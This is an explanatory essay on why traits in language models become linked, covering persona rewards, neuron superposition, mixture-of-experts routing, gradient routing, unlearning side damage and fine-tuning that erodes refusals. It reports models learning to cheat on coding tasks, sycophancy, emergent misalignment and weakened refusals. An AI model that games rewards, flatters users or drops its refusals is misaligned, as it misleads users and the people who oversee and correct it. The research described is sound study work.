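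However, Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit through examples, while OpenAI's reward worked through reinforcement learning, which may spread habits more readily. In Zhao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, a model learned to cheat on coding tasks under a prompt that called it an expert programmer. It cheated 49.8% of the time under that prompt and 53.6% under one that told it not to cheat. So the Nerdy reward may have spread the habit even without reused data.

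OpenAI's repair doesn't show how much each route contributed, because the company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data at the same time. A two-by-two design, which tests each change with and without the other, would separate the two routes. Bhalla and colleagues made a similar comparison with Llama-3.1-8B. They altered training examples for 5% of the prompts so that the answers mentioned goblins or showed another trait, such as overconfidence. They then tried four remedies separately, including filtering the data and subtracting a score for the trait from the reward. The remedies substantially reduced the traits overall, but filtering was less reliable for broad traits that don't depend on a few words.

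The goblin case is much better evidence than the April update. Anyone can count a word, whereas measuring sycophancy requires a judge and a definition. OpenAI could also compare the same model with and without the Nerdy prompt, and it examined the reward. When it retired the Nerdy personality in March, goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, which shows the effect of removing one option from the product. The GPT-4o rollback offers nothing comparable. Still, the goblin case mainly concerns one habit spreading between settings, so it reveals less about how two different traits become linked.

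### Testing ingredients one at a time

Some developers have since published tests of separate ingredients, but the clearest examples involve prompts, which are easy to change. After xAI's chatbot Grok posted offensive messages in July 2025, the company tested its instructions to find the lines responsible. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

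In April 2026, after users complained that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had become worse in several ways, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the complaints to three changes with different start dates. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, one contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and one added an instruction to be brief. Together they looked like a single general decline. The bug made Claude forgetful, and Anthropic believes it also used up customers' allowances faster because the system had to process more text afresh. The complaints therefore had both separate causes that happened to overlap and a single cause with two effects.

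Weeks of testing had found no problem with the instruction to be brief. Anthropic discovered the problem only when it removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each and ran a wider range of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Removing one line at a time reveals only the effects that the tests can detect.

Outsiders can run such tests for training data when a developer publishes all of it, as the research institute Ai2 did for its model Tülu 3. One of the model's datasets has about 11,000 prompts that teach it to push back against users and be less sycophantic. About 250 of them teach it to reject false claims about inventions, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that Tülu 3 had also learned to deny the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

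Murray and colleagues retrained the model with different numbers of these examples. Either removing the false claims or adding true ones with correct answers made the model less likely to reject true statements, and every version still rejected more than 90% of false ones. The model had learned both to correct users and to contradict them needlessly from the same data, and changing that data largely separated the two traits. Removing the whole anti-sycophancy dataset also made the model contradict users less often in general. Murray and colleagues read this as a sign that datasets interact, though two datasets that each add a little contradiction could produce the same result. Their retraining didn't include a full round of reinforcement learning, so it can't test the kind of interaction between rewards that OpenAI suspects in the GPT-4o update.

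## Do separate modules inside a network keep traits apart?

Murray and colleagues separated two of Tülu 3's traits by editing its training data. Developers would need such edits less often if different parts of a network produced different traits. Genes are partly organized this way. In modular pleiotropy, a gene that affects several traits mostly affects related ones, such as several measurements of the same bone, so a mutation could reshape the jaw without also harming the heart.

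### Modules of genes and modules of a network

Zhang describes how researchers tested for modules in yeast, nematode worms and mice. They linked a gene to a trait if disabling the gene changed the trait. They then shuffled the links at random, keeping the number of links for each gene and each trait the same. The real links clustered into modules more than the shuffled ones did, by dozens of standard deviations.

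Chance therefore can't explain the clustering, but the modules may still contain side effects poorly. A common measure of modularity is

Q = share of links inside modules − share expected if links were random

With two modules of equal size, about 50% of random links fall inside a module. If 80% of the real links fall inside one, Q is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. With a million links, a share of 52% would be about 40 standard deviations above chance, but Q would be only 0.02.

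Some of the clustering also comes from measuring nearly the same thing several times, as when studies measure many features of cell shape. In a survey of 558 human traits, genes with any association had a median of five associated traits, but two genes had 123 each, though linkage may account for some of these associations. Modular pleiotropy is well supported as a tendency, but it doesn't guarantee that a mutation's effects stay within one module.

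Researchers could measure modularity in a trained network by removing each component in turn, scoring many traits, and recording which ones change. Finding the neurons that a model uses for one task is not enough, because the same neurons may matter just as much for other tasks. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a search doesn't establish that the model contains causally independent modules.

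### Accidental sharing

Each layer of a language model has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier words, and a block of neurons, which then processes each word separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, a running list of activations that every later layer reads. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. In the best-known example, a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a language model used one neuron for both polite phrases and tax law, training it to be more polite could change its answers about tax.

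Many researchers explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that some neurons must then correspond to more than one feature. The extra features fit because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, positive or negative. In a model with 5,120 dimensions that is 0.014, so a push of 10 along one direction moves the activations by about 0.14 along the other. Even the closest of a million random directions to a given direction would have a cosine of only about 0.07 with it.

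Random packing should therefore cause many tiny side effects and few large ones. A strong coupling is more likely if training has put two directions close together for a reason, as it did with "December" and "Christmas". This arithmetic assumes that side effects grow in proportion to the push, which isn't always true. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that steers a model toward four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer toward one task but, when added together, steer toward an unrelated one.

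Features with unrelated meanings may overlap for reasons other than chance. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues looked for pairs of such features that interfere strongly with each other. In one example, they steered a model along a direction for Beethoven while it completed a sentence about trying a new recipe. The same pairings recurred across models with different designs and training. If models packed features at random, each would have its own pairings, so the recurring ones probably reflect associations in text that the models have in common.

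### Do most neurons have one job?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, who had helped find the original evidence for superposition in Inception v1, argued that researchers had misread it and that the cat-and-car neuron, for instance, responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a "pole". *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. This is a large change from 2023, when GPT-4 could write short explanations that accounted for more than half of the variation in only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

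Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mess arises because neurons branch out as they learn. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. In smaller image models, neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, but didn't combine unrelated ones. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job.

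*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) has since provided more systematic evidence from the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's experts, the specialized blocks described below, raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are polysemantic, such as one for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

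In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" in response to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the fourth Gospel, so it adds a single concept even though the topics that activate it seem unrelated.

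Some measures of polysemanticity may exaggerate it for a similar reason. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about both money and rivers detects one thing, the word itself. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the neurons in GPT-2 that detect a word's form are insensitive to its meaning, and that the usual measures mostly flag these neurons.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test of switching off weak neurons to 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons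 for each word, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. So even if each neuron does one simple thing, many thousands of them contribute to each word.

Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. This would matter for traits because researchers usually look for persona directions in the residual stream. Goodfire's evidence seems strong enough to reject the view that most neurons are arbitrary mixtures, but it is much less informative about overlap between directions that involve many neurons.

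A neuron with one job can also affect many traits. One yeast gene's product performs a single chemical reaction, which the cell uses to make both an amino acid and building blocks for DNA. According to Zhang, this is the more common kind of pleiotropy in yeast. Genes that matter in many environments have about as many molecular functions as other genes, but take part in more biological processes. Similarly, a neuron that detects only that the user is upset could make a model both warmer and more likely to agree. The two traits would then share a mechanism even though the neuron is not polysemantic.

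### How mixture-of-experts models route text

Some language models have modules by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller blocks of neurons, called experts, instead of one large block. For each token, the model runs only a few of them. A small component called the router chooses which. In a common version, it multiplies the token's activations h by a list of weights w_i for each expert, which gives a score

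r_i = w_i · h

The layer keeps the K experts with the highest scores and converts these scores into shares that add up to 1:

g_i = exp(r_i) / Σ exp(r_j), summed over the chosen experts

It then runs the chosen experts and adds their outputs E_i(h) to the residual stream:

h′ = h + Σ g_i E_i(h)

If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and K is 2, the top two run, with their outputs weighted 73% and 27%, and the other two don't run.

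Routing tokens to different experts could confine a trait to some of them, because a training example changes only the experts that process its tokens. If conversations about grief and questions about geography went to different experts, training a model to comfort grieving people would leave the geography experts unchanged.

But every token passes through the same attention layers and routers, and in some models through a shared expert that always runs. Training can change all of these. The experts also write to the same residual stream. If one expert shifts that stream along a persona direction, every later layer can respond, including later routers, which may then choose different experts. A model can also express a tone in almost any sentence, so a trait like warmth may never be limited to one group of tokens.

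### What do experts specialize in?

Researchers measure an expert's specialization by comparing the text it receives with the text the whole layer receives. Without this comparison, every expert would seem to specialize in common words like "the". *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) sorts tokens into clusters and gives each expert two scores, one based on the tokens the router sends to it and the other on the tokens its output makes more likely. A score is zero if the expert's tokens fall into the clusters in the same proportions as the layer average. An expert on a broad topic should score high on both. One that receives mostly medical text, but whose output favors no particular kind of token, would score high only on the first.

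*RouterInterp* (2026) divides a topic's share of an expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. If code makes up 30% of an expert's tokens but 10% of all tokens, the ratio is 3. The paper argues that each expert handles a scattered collection of very narrow topics. If experts specialized in whole topics, most ratios would be near zero and a few would be very high. The paper also describes a 2024 analysis of the model Mixtral, which found little difference in routing between kinds of text and concluded that routing depends more on syntax than on topic.

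*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that topic still affects which experts a model uses. Texts on different topics activate some of the same experts, partly because they share many kinds of token. But when only those shared tokens are compared, most of the experts' specialization by topic remains. Experts therefore seem to specialize by both token and topic, though less neatly than the name "expert" suggests.

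The router's sorting can also make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron that receives only legal text will seem to specialize in law, even if it would also respond to recipes. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This may not apply to the model that Goodfire tested, where routing depends much less on the token.

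None of these measures shows whether experts specialize in behaviors such as refusal or flattery. To find out, researchers would have to switch off one expert at a time and score each trait. An earlier result suggests that experts don't confine such traits very well. Costa and Vicente found signs of characters blurring together in Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, after it was trained on insecure code. The training therefore affected much more than the model's coding, although the change may have occurred mainly in the shared attention layers.

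### Building separation in during training

Developers can also use gradient routing to make a model store something, such as knowledge of a dangerous subject, in a reserved part of the network. They do this by controlling which weights each training example can change. After training, they can delete the reserved part. Versions of the method differ mainly in how they handle ordinary examples.

| Method | On target examples | On ordinary examples |
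|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking in *Memorization Sinks* | Only the reserved neurons learn | Only the other neurons learn, but the reserved ones still run |
| Selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering* | Only the reserved weights learn | The model trains with the reserved weights set to zero |
| Relocation in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* | Only the reserved experts and the routers learn | The routers can't choose the reserved experts |

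*Memorization Sinks* (2025) tried to collect memorized passages in reserved neurons, identifying the passages by their repetition in the training data. The model was worse than a normally trained one even with the reserved neurons in place. Removing them also hurt its predictions on other text, and this damage grew as training went on. A likely reason is that the reserved neurons kept running on ordinary text, so the rest of the network could come to depend on them.

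*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) addresses this by running some of the training without the reserved weights. It also blocks changes to the ordinary weights directly. The original gradient routing blocked the training signal at the activations, which disrupts learning in the remaining weights and still lets some of the target knowledge leak into the ordinary ones. Both versions share another drawback, because the ordinary weights learn less from the target examples. A biology article also teaches grammar and arithmetic, and if the model stores everything from the article in its reserved weights, it loses what it learned about those subjects too when the developer deletes them.

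*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to an existing mixture-of-experts model that already has hazardous knowledge. It freezes the attention layers and any shared experts, then trains reserved experts on the hazardous material. On ordinary text, it sets the router's scores for the reserved experts to minus infinity, so the router can only choose the original experts. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts is meant to decay because ordinary text no longer supports it, but any that is already in the frozen layers stays there.

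All of these methods depend on sorting examples into target and ordinary ones. This is feasible for biology or memorized passages, which occur in some documents and not in others. It is much harder for flattery or warmth, because almost every answer has some tone, and answers labeled ordinary may contain plenty of mild flattery. If warmth and agreement come from a single mechanism, confining it to reserved weights won't separate them, and deleting those weights would remove both.

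In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons before and after fine-tuning in several models, including some with emergent misalignment. They found that fine-tuning tends to reuse neuron functions from pretraining. If those functions already serve many topics, a new character trait will probably spread across topics too.

Modular structure probably limits shared mechanisms for knowledge and skills more than for character. Expert modules partly separate topics, but the persona directions that Nadaf extracted from four domains overlapped far more than random directions would. The main counterevidence is from Li, Dai and colleagues, who found that the misalignment directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular in one model. Bad behavior may therefore also be partly modular, with separate mechanisms for different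 kinds of task.

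## What does the side damage of unlearning and editing reveal?

Researchers can remove a piece of knowledge from a language model and test what else gets worse, much as geneticists delete a gene and measure many traits. If removing facts about a space disaster also damages facts about the spacecraft, the model may rely on some of the same components for both, which researchers call entanglement. But an imprecise removal method could do the same damage even if the two sets of facts shared no components.

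### How unlearning and editing work

Unlearning is further training intended to make a model lose some knowledge or behavior. One common method, weighted gradient ascent, uses a forget set of texts the model should lose and a retain set of texts it should keep. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, give its objective as

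L = CE(retain) − λ CE_w(forget)

CE is the model's average prediction error, and λ sets how much forgetting counts. Training lowers L, which reduces errors on the retain set and increases them on the forget set. The subscript w means that the method multiplies each word's error by p^α, where p is the probability the model currently gives that word. With α = 1, a word with a probability of 90% has a weight of 0.9, and a word with a probability of 1% has a weight of 0.01. Without these weights, training would keep lowering the probability of words the model hardly predicts anymore, which could harm the rest of the model for little gain.

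Model editing changes a stored fact by altering particular weights. ROME, a method from 2022, treats a block of neurons in one layer as a lookup table. A subject such as "Eiffel Tower" produces a list of activations k* (the key), and a weight matrix W turns it into an output Wk* (the value) that helps produce the answer. The researcher first finds a layer that strongly affects the answer, then searches for a new value v* that makes the model answer "Rome" instead of "Paris". Finally, the researcher replaces W with a matrix W′ for which

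W′k* = v*, with Σ |W′k − Wk|² as small as possible

where the sum runs over keys k from ordinary text. The solution changes the output for any other key by

W′k − Wk = s(v* − Wk*)

If ordinary keys all have the same length and are spread evenly across all directions, s is the cosine similarity between k and k*. An edit therefore also affects facts with similar keys, just as steering along one direction also moves activations along overlapping directions.

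Researchers first worried that edits spread too little. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for the further changes that should follow from an edit. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. The editing methods it tested often failed to make these changes consistently. Later work used the term for unwanted changes too, and *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argued that they come mainly from correlations inside the model.

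Many successive edits can also degrade a model's general abilities, but this is poor evidence of entanglement because small side effects can add up. If each of 1,000 edits moves an unrelated fact's output by 1% in a random direction, the total movement is typically about 32%, even though no single edit did noticeable harm.

### Telling sharing from clumsiness

To separate the two explanations, researchers can test the model on the forget set, a nearby set about related topics and a distant set about unrelated ones. In this invented example, three methods remove the same facts equally well.

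| Questions | Accuracy before | After method A | After method B | After method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 90% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Nearby set | 90% | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| Distant set | 90% | 87% | 36% | 66% |

With method A, the damage fades with distance, which suggests that the nearby facts share something with the target. Method B does the same damage to nearby and distant facts, so it is probably just blunt. Method C does both. If we treat its 24-point loss on the distant set as general damage, we can subtract it from the other losses:

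spillover = (nearby loss − distant loss) / (forget loss − distant loss)

This gives (42 − 24)/(60 − 24), or 50%, for method C, compared with 37% for method A and zero for method B.

*PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) made this kind of comparison with 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each. It applied three unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and measured perplexity, which rises when a model gives a text lower probability. In all six combinations of method and model, perplexity rose most on the forget set, less on other passages about the same subject and least on other subjects. Plain gradient ascent, which has no retain set to limit the damage, raised Llama's perplexity to 5.2 times its original level on the forget set, 3.8 times on the same subject and 2.4 times on other subjects.

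That pattern fits entanglement, but much of the damage was indiscriminate. Su and colleagues also gave the Llama models multiple-choice questions about the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same subject and 2.9 on other subjects, a spillover of only 11%. Applying the same formula to the logarithm of perplexity in this test gives 54%. Passages about the same subject share vocabulary and phrasing, which affect perplexity more than they affect answers to questions, so the 11% figure is probably the better guide to knowledge. But it is imprecise, because it depends on a difference of 0.7 points between the same subject and other subjects.

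Su and colleagues partly predicted the damage from the distance between two sets of texts, which they computed with a separate small model. In Llama, this distance alone had rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.60 with the actual damage. Damage that fades with distance may therefore reflect how similar the texts are, and it doesn't identify a component the model uses for both.

A low score for distant damage can also be misleading, because unlearning can leave gaps that standard tests miss. To find these gaps, *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) trained a second model to search for prompts that an unlearned model answers badly.

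### Six methods, one target

Side damage that recurs under different methods is better evidence of a shared mechanism than damage seen with only one method. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) used six methods to remove facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster from Llama-3.2-3B. The questions closest to the removed facts were about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. The table shows the share of questions the model still answered correctly.

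| Method | Disaster, direct questions | The shuttle itself | More distant topics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 44% | 48% | 86% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 0% | 19% | 64% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 43% | 88% |
| NPO | 16% | 16% | 38% | 85% |
| PDU | 12% | 12% | 34% | 87% |
| RMU | 4% | 0% | 45% | 84% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 43% | 87% |

All six methods destroyed most or all of the model's knowledge of the shuttle. Five left its general knowledge almost intact, but GradDiff, a close relative of weighted gradient ascent, damaged it much more.

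The training data weakens this as evidence of entanglement, because the retain set contained related topics but nothing about the shuttle apart from the disaster. Peleg and colleagues repeated the experiment with a retain set that included other facts about the shuttle, then tested the models on different questions. Five of the six methods now had higher average accuracy on everything the model should have kept, and the best method reached 50.5%, compared with 51.1% before unlearning. Even after removing four topics in succession, that method kept accuracy on the nearest facts at 39%, compared with 44% originally, while four others ended between 17% and 31%. So the facts were close enough for careless training to remove them together, but they didn't depend inseparably on the same component.

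Some of the damage was tied to the name "Challenger" and had nothing to do with spaceflight. After unlearning with the first retain set, five of the six methods left the model unable to say which letter is the first to repeat in "Challenger". RMU, which pushes the activations for forget texts toward a random direction, disrupted answers whenever "Challenger" was capitalized but not when it was lowercase. The model had learned to react to a word that appeared in the forget set but not in the retain set.

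### Does overlap inside the model cause the damage?

If entanglement causes side damage, overlap measured inside the model beforehand should predict it. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,000 pairs of facts, using five editing methods and three models. For each pair, they measured the cosine similarity of the two facts' activations, edited one fact and recorded how much the model's output for the other changed. The rank correlation between similarity and change ranged from 0.70 to 0.92.

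Those figures probably overstate how well the measure would work on randomly chosen facts, because Baser and colleagues selected pairs to cover a wide range of effects. Their layer-by-layer analysis also gives lower correlations for Llama 3, between 0.62 and 0.71. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, since all five locate a fact in particular layers and change the weights there. The formula for ROME already implies that similar keys will move together.

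Facts about different subjects often overlapped. In the model GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen overlapped strongly with 1,257 of the roughly 11,427 other facts in the collection. But the collection used only 212 forms of wording, so some facts may have overlapped because their sentences were alike. *PrivUn* (2026) similarly found that when models unlearned personal information, the effects spread through shared representations and did not follow logical connections such as the relationships in people's social networks.

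Wybitul and colleagues varied the overlap directly. They trained six small models on the same Wikipedia text, using gradient masking for different fractions of the training to separate biology from other subjects. They then made each model unlearn biology by three methods. At the same level of forgetting, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much on other subjects as the most entangled one, under both weighted gradient ascent and RMU. Under the third method, which moves all the weights away from their original values, they lost about three quarters as much, with overlapping error bars.

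This is the best evidence that entanglement causes some side damage, because the data and unlearning methods stayed the same. But the masking also concentrates biology knowledge in a few reserved weights, so the benefit may come partly from where that knowledge is stored rather than how much it overlaps with other knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties too.

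### When the knowledge is still there

A method may suppress an answer without removing what produces it. In that case, little side damage doesn't show that two abilities are separate, because the method may never have changed the component they share. For example, a developer could stop a model from naming a shuttle's crew by blocking the names at the output, which would leave every other fact about the crew intact.

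In the Challenger experiment, a model unlearned with RMU answered only 4% of direct questions about the disaster, but it revealed 80% of the facts when Peleg and colleagues added indirect questions, such as ones that gave the date and left out the shuttle's name. Yet its accuracy on direct questions about the shuttle itself had fallen to zero. This damage showed how far the suppression had spread, but showed little about how the model stored the facts. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) similarly reports that models became worse at answering questions about the targeted information but still gave the supposedly forgotten text high probability.

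Researchers can also check for relearning by training the model further and seeing how quickly the lost ability returns. A fast return suggests that the mechanism behind it was still there. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports that a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning brought back some of the harmful behavior its method had removed, and concludes that the method suppresses harmful capabilities without fully erasing them. Unlearning may look more effective when it is tested on facts that researchers have just taught the model, since *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) warns that undoing recent fine-tuning may be much easier than removing knowledge from pretraining.

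*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that entanglement predicted which knowledge survived unlearning, but the correlation was positive for one method and negative for another. It attributes the difference to whether a method only suppresses the output or disrupts retrieval of the knowledge. Researchers therefore need to know what a method removed before they can interpret its side damage.

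### Models that never saw the data

Training a new model without the relevant text avoids this problem, because there is nothing to suppress. It also provides a standard for how much side damage is justified. *Position* (2026) defines unlearning as making a model equivalent to one retrained without the data. If the removed data helped teach some other ability, the unlearned model should lose that ability too. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) would call meeting this definition untraining, and it reserves "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behavior. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) applied the retraining standard to image classifiers and found that several unlearning methods caused errors on images similar to the forget set that a retrained classifier still handled correctly.

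Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from language models' pretraining text and checked whether the models also got worse at biology, a closely related subject. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities. These models could apparently learn biology without medicine, at least well enough to answer multiple-choice questions.

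Removing whole documents reduced biology ability more than removing only the medical words and phrases did, for the same loss of medical ability. Documents about medicine often explain some biology, so filtering them out removes both. Part of biology's apparent dependence on medicine therefore came from their co-occurrence in the same documents, much as two neighboring genes can look like one on a coarse genetic map.

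In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did a larger version with 6.9-billion-parameter models, filtering text about biology that could aid weapons development out of the pretraining data. They saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations on the unwanted subject. The filtered models could still answer questions about the subject when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, but circuit breaking impaired this ability. Since the filtered models could do this without having learned the subject in pretraining, the impairment was side damage from circuit breaking. Further training on unrelated text quickly undid the circuit breaking but didn't restore the filtered knowledge.

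*Beyond Data Filtering* found a similar difference in a much smaller model. In its relearning test, a model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed only about a seventh as much biology text to recover as models trained without biology articles. But slow relearning can reflect more than missing knowledge. In *DETER* (2026), models that researchers had also trained against medical text during pretraining were harder to teach medicine than models that had merely never seen such text, so something in the first group must have been hindering the learning.

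Filtering, like any change to the training data, shows only what a model can learn separately, so an ordinary model that learned both medicine and biology may still use shared components for them.

### From facts to traits

Filtering has given disappointing results for tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies that a model can show without specific knowledge.

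Removing examples of a trait from the training data might even make it harder to separate from others. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of OLMo-1B on the same clean text plus different amounts of posts from the offensive forum 4chan. When 4chan posts made up 10% of the training text, the model's toxicity score rose from 41 to 50 out of 100. But weak steering away from toxicity then lowered it to 16, compared with 36 for the model trained only on clean text, with almost the same prediction error on ordinary text. They propose that a model trained on few examples of toxicity represents it in directions that overlap with other features, but they measured this overlap only in a toy network. In OLMo, they found that simple detectors recognized toxicity more accurately from the activations of the model trained on 4chan posts, which fits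 the explanation but doesn't establish it.

Unlearning a behavior can also affect other behaviors, much like the damage to facts. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained two models with about 7 billion parameters to stop refusing requests in one area, such as cybersecurity, and found that they could become less likely to refuse in unrelated areas too. The effect was stronger for concepts with similar representations in the early layers. Adding a few examples from the affected areas to the training largely restored the refusals, as adding facts about the shuttle had protected knowledge of it.

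For traits, however, distance between topics may be the wrong measure. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that emergent misalignment varied relatively little between subject areas and more between tasks, with advice and tutoring affecting each other strongly. A shared character could produce the same change on every topic, so damage that would indicate a blunt method when editing facts might indicate a shared mechanism when editing traits. The distant set should therefore include unrelated traits and skills, not just unrelated topics. If several methods of unlearning sycophancy all made a model colder on every subject but left its humor, caution and accuracy unchanged, a blunt method would be an unlikely explanation. The developer would still have to check whether the training examples had paired disagreement with a cold tone.

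## Do links between safety and capability survive further fine-tuning?

Most people who fine-tune a language model aren't trying to change how safe it is. A hospital may want better answers to medical questions, and a software company may want answers in its own format. If the model's safe behavior and its abilities depend on a shared mechanism, this training should preserve both or damage both. If they have separate causes and only appeared together in the same release, training can change them independently, and the model may get better at medicine while it gets worse at refusing harmful requests.

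The two predictions are harder to separate in practice. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize the harm, which probably draws on the same knowledge as many other tasks, and it also has to be inclined to refuse. Fine-tuning could weaken that inclination and leave the knowledge intact. Accuracy on the new task is also a poor measure of capability, because the training raises it directly. Abilities that the new data doesn't cover are a better measure.

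### Harmless data and refusals

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behavior. An early paper on the problem was Qi, Zeng and colleagues' "Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!" Several groups have since found that harmless datasets can have this effect, as Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) recount in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*.

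*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed explanations for why further fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or only a small share of the weights. Models may also be elastic, meaning further training quickly pulls them back toward what they learned in pretraining, which used far more data. The new data matters too, including how closely it resembles the safety training data. In most of these explanations, safety is a thin layer on top of older skills, which fits separate causes better than a shared mechanism.

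In *RefusalGuard* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless medical questions and on general instructions. In one case, the model answered 79% of the questions in its new task correctly but complied with 33% to 38% of harmful requests on three safety tests. When the researchers protected the model's internal representation of refusal during training, compliance stayed low and the model still performed competitively on the task. So a model can learn these tasks without losing its refusals, which suggests that the loss is a side effect of how the training changes the weights.

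Vishnubhotla and colleagues tracked safety and accuracy while fine-tuning four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets covering school math, science, reading comprehension and general instructions. They trained each model on each dataset with four LoRA settings, and asked the model 1,840 unsafe questions after each of five passes through the data.

Accuracy on the trained task rose throughout training for nearly every model and dataset. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes through the data, then less common. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B, which had given many harmful answers to begin with, was safer. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, became more harmful on average.

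Safety and accuracy therefore moved separately, as expected if they have separate causes, but most of the damage was temporary. The last checkpoint was usually the most accurate, so a developer would probably keep it. These results are milder than those in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, where every fine-tuned model scored higher for harmfulness, and they show that the result of such a test can depend on when the researchers stop training. All four models are small, so the results may not carry over to the leading models.

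### Broken answers that look dangerous

Some of the apparent harm was a measurement error. Two of the datasets required answers of a single letter or word, and some of the models trained on them began to answer almost everything that way, including the unsafe questions. The judge model, Llama Guard, labeled many of these answers unsafe, even though replying "B" to a request for dangerous instructions gives no dangerous help. These models had lost the ability to write a sensible answer, but this was scored as a loss of safety. Someone who relied on the scores would conclude that safety and capability had fallen together, and might look for a shared mechanism that doesn't exist.

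The choice of judge also matters when the answers are coherent. For models trained on general instructions, Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard's harmfulness scores with a second judge's verdicts on whether the model had complied. The two measures did not match, partly because a model can answer an unsafe question with a warning and some useful references, which is neither a refusal nor harmful.

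Larger models can also become incoherent and misaligned at the same time. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave mildly incoherent and misaligned answers after only 5 to 10 steps of fine-tuning on harmless answers written by people.

### Rewarding good behavior directly

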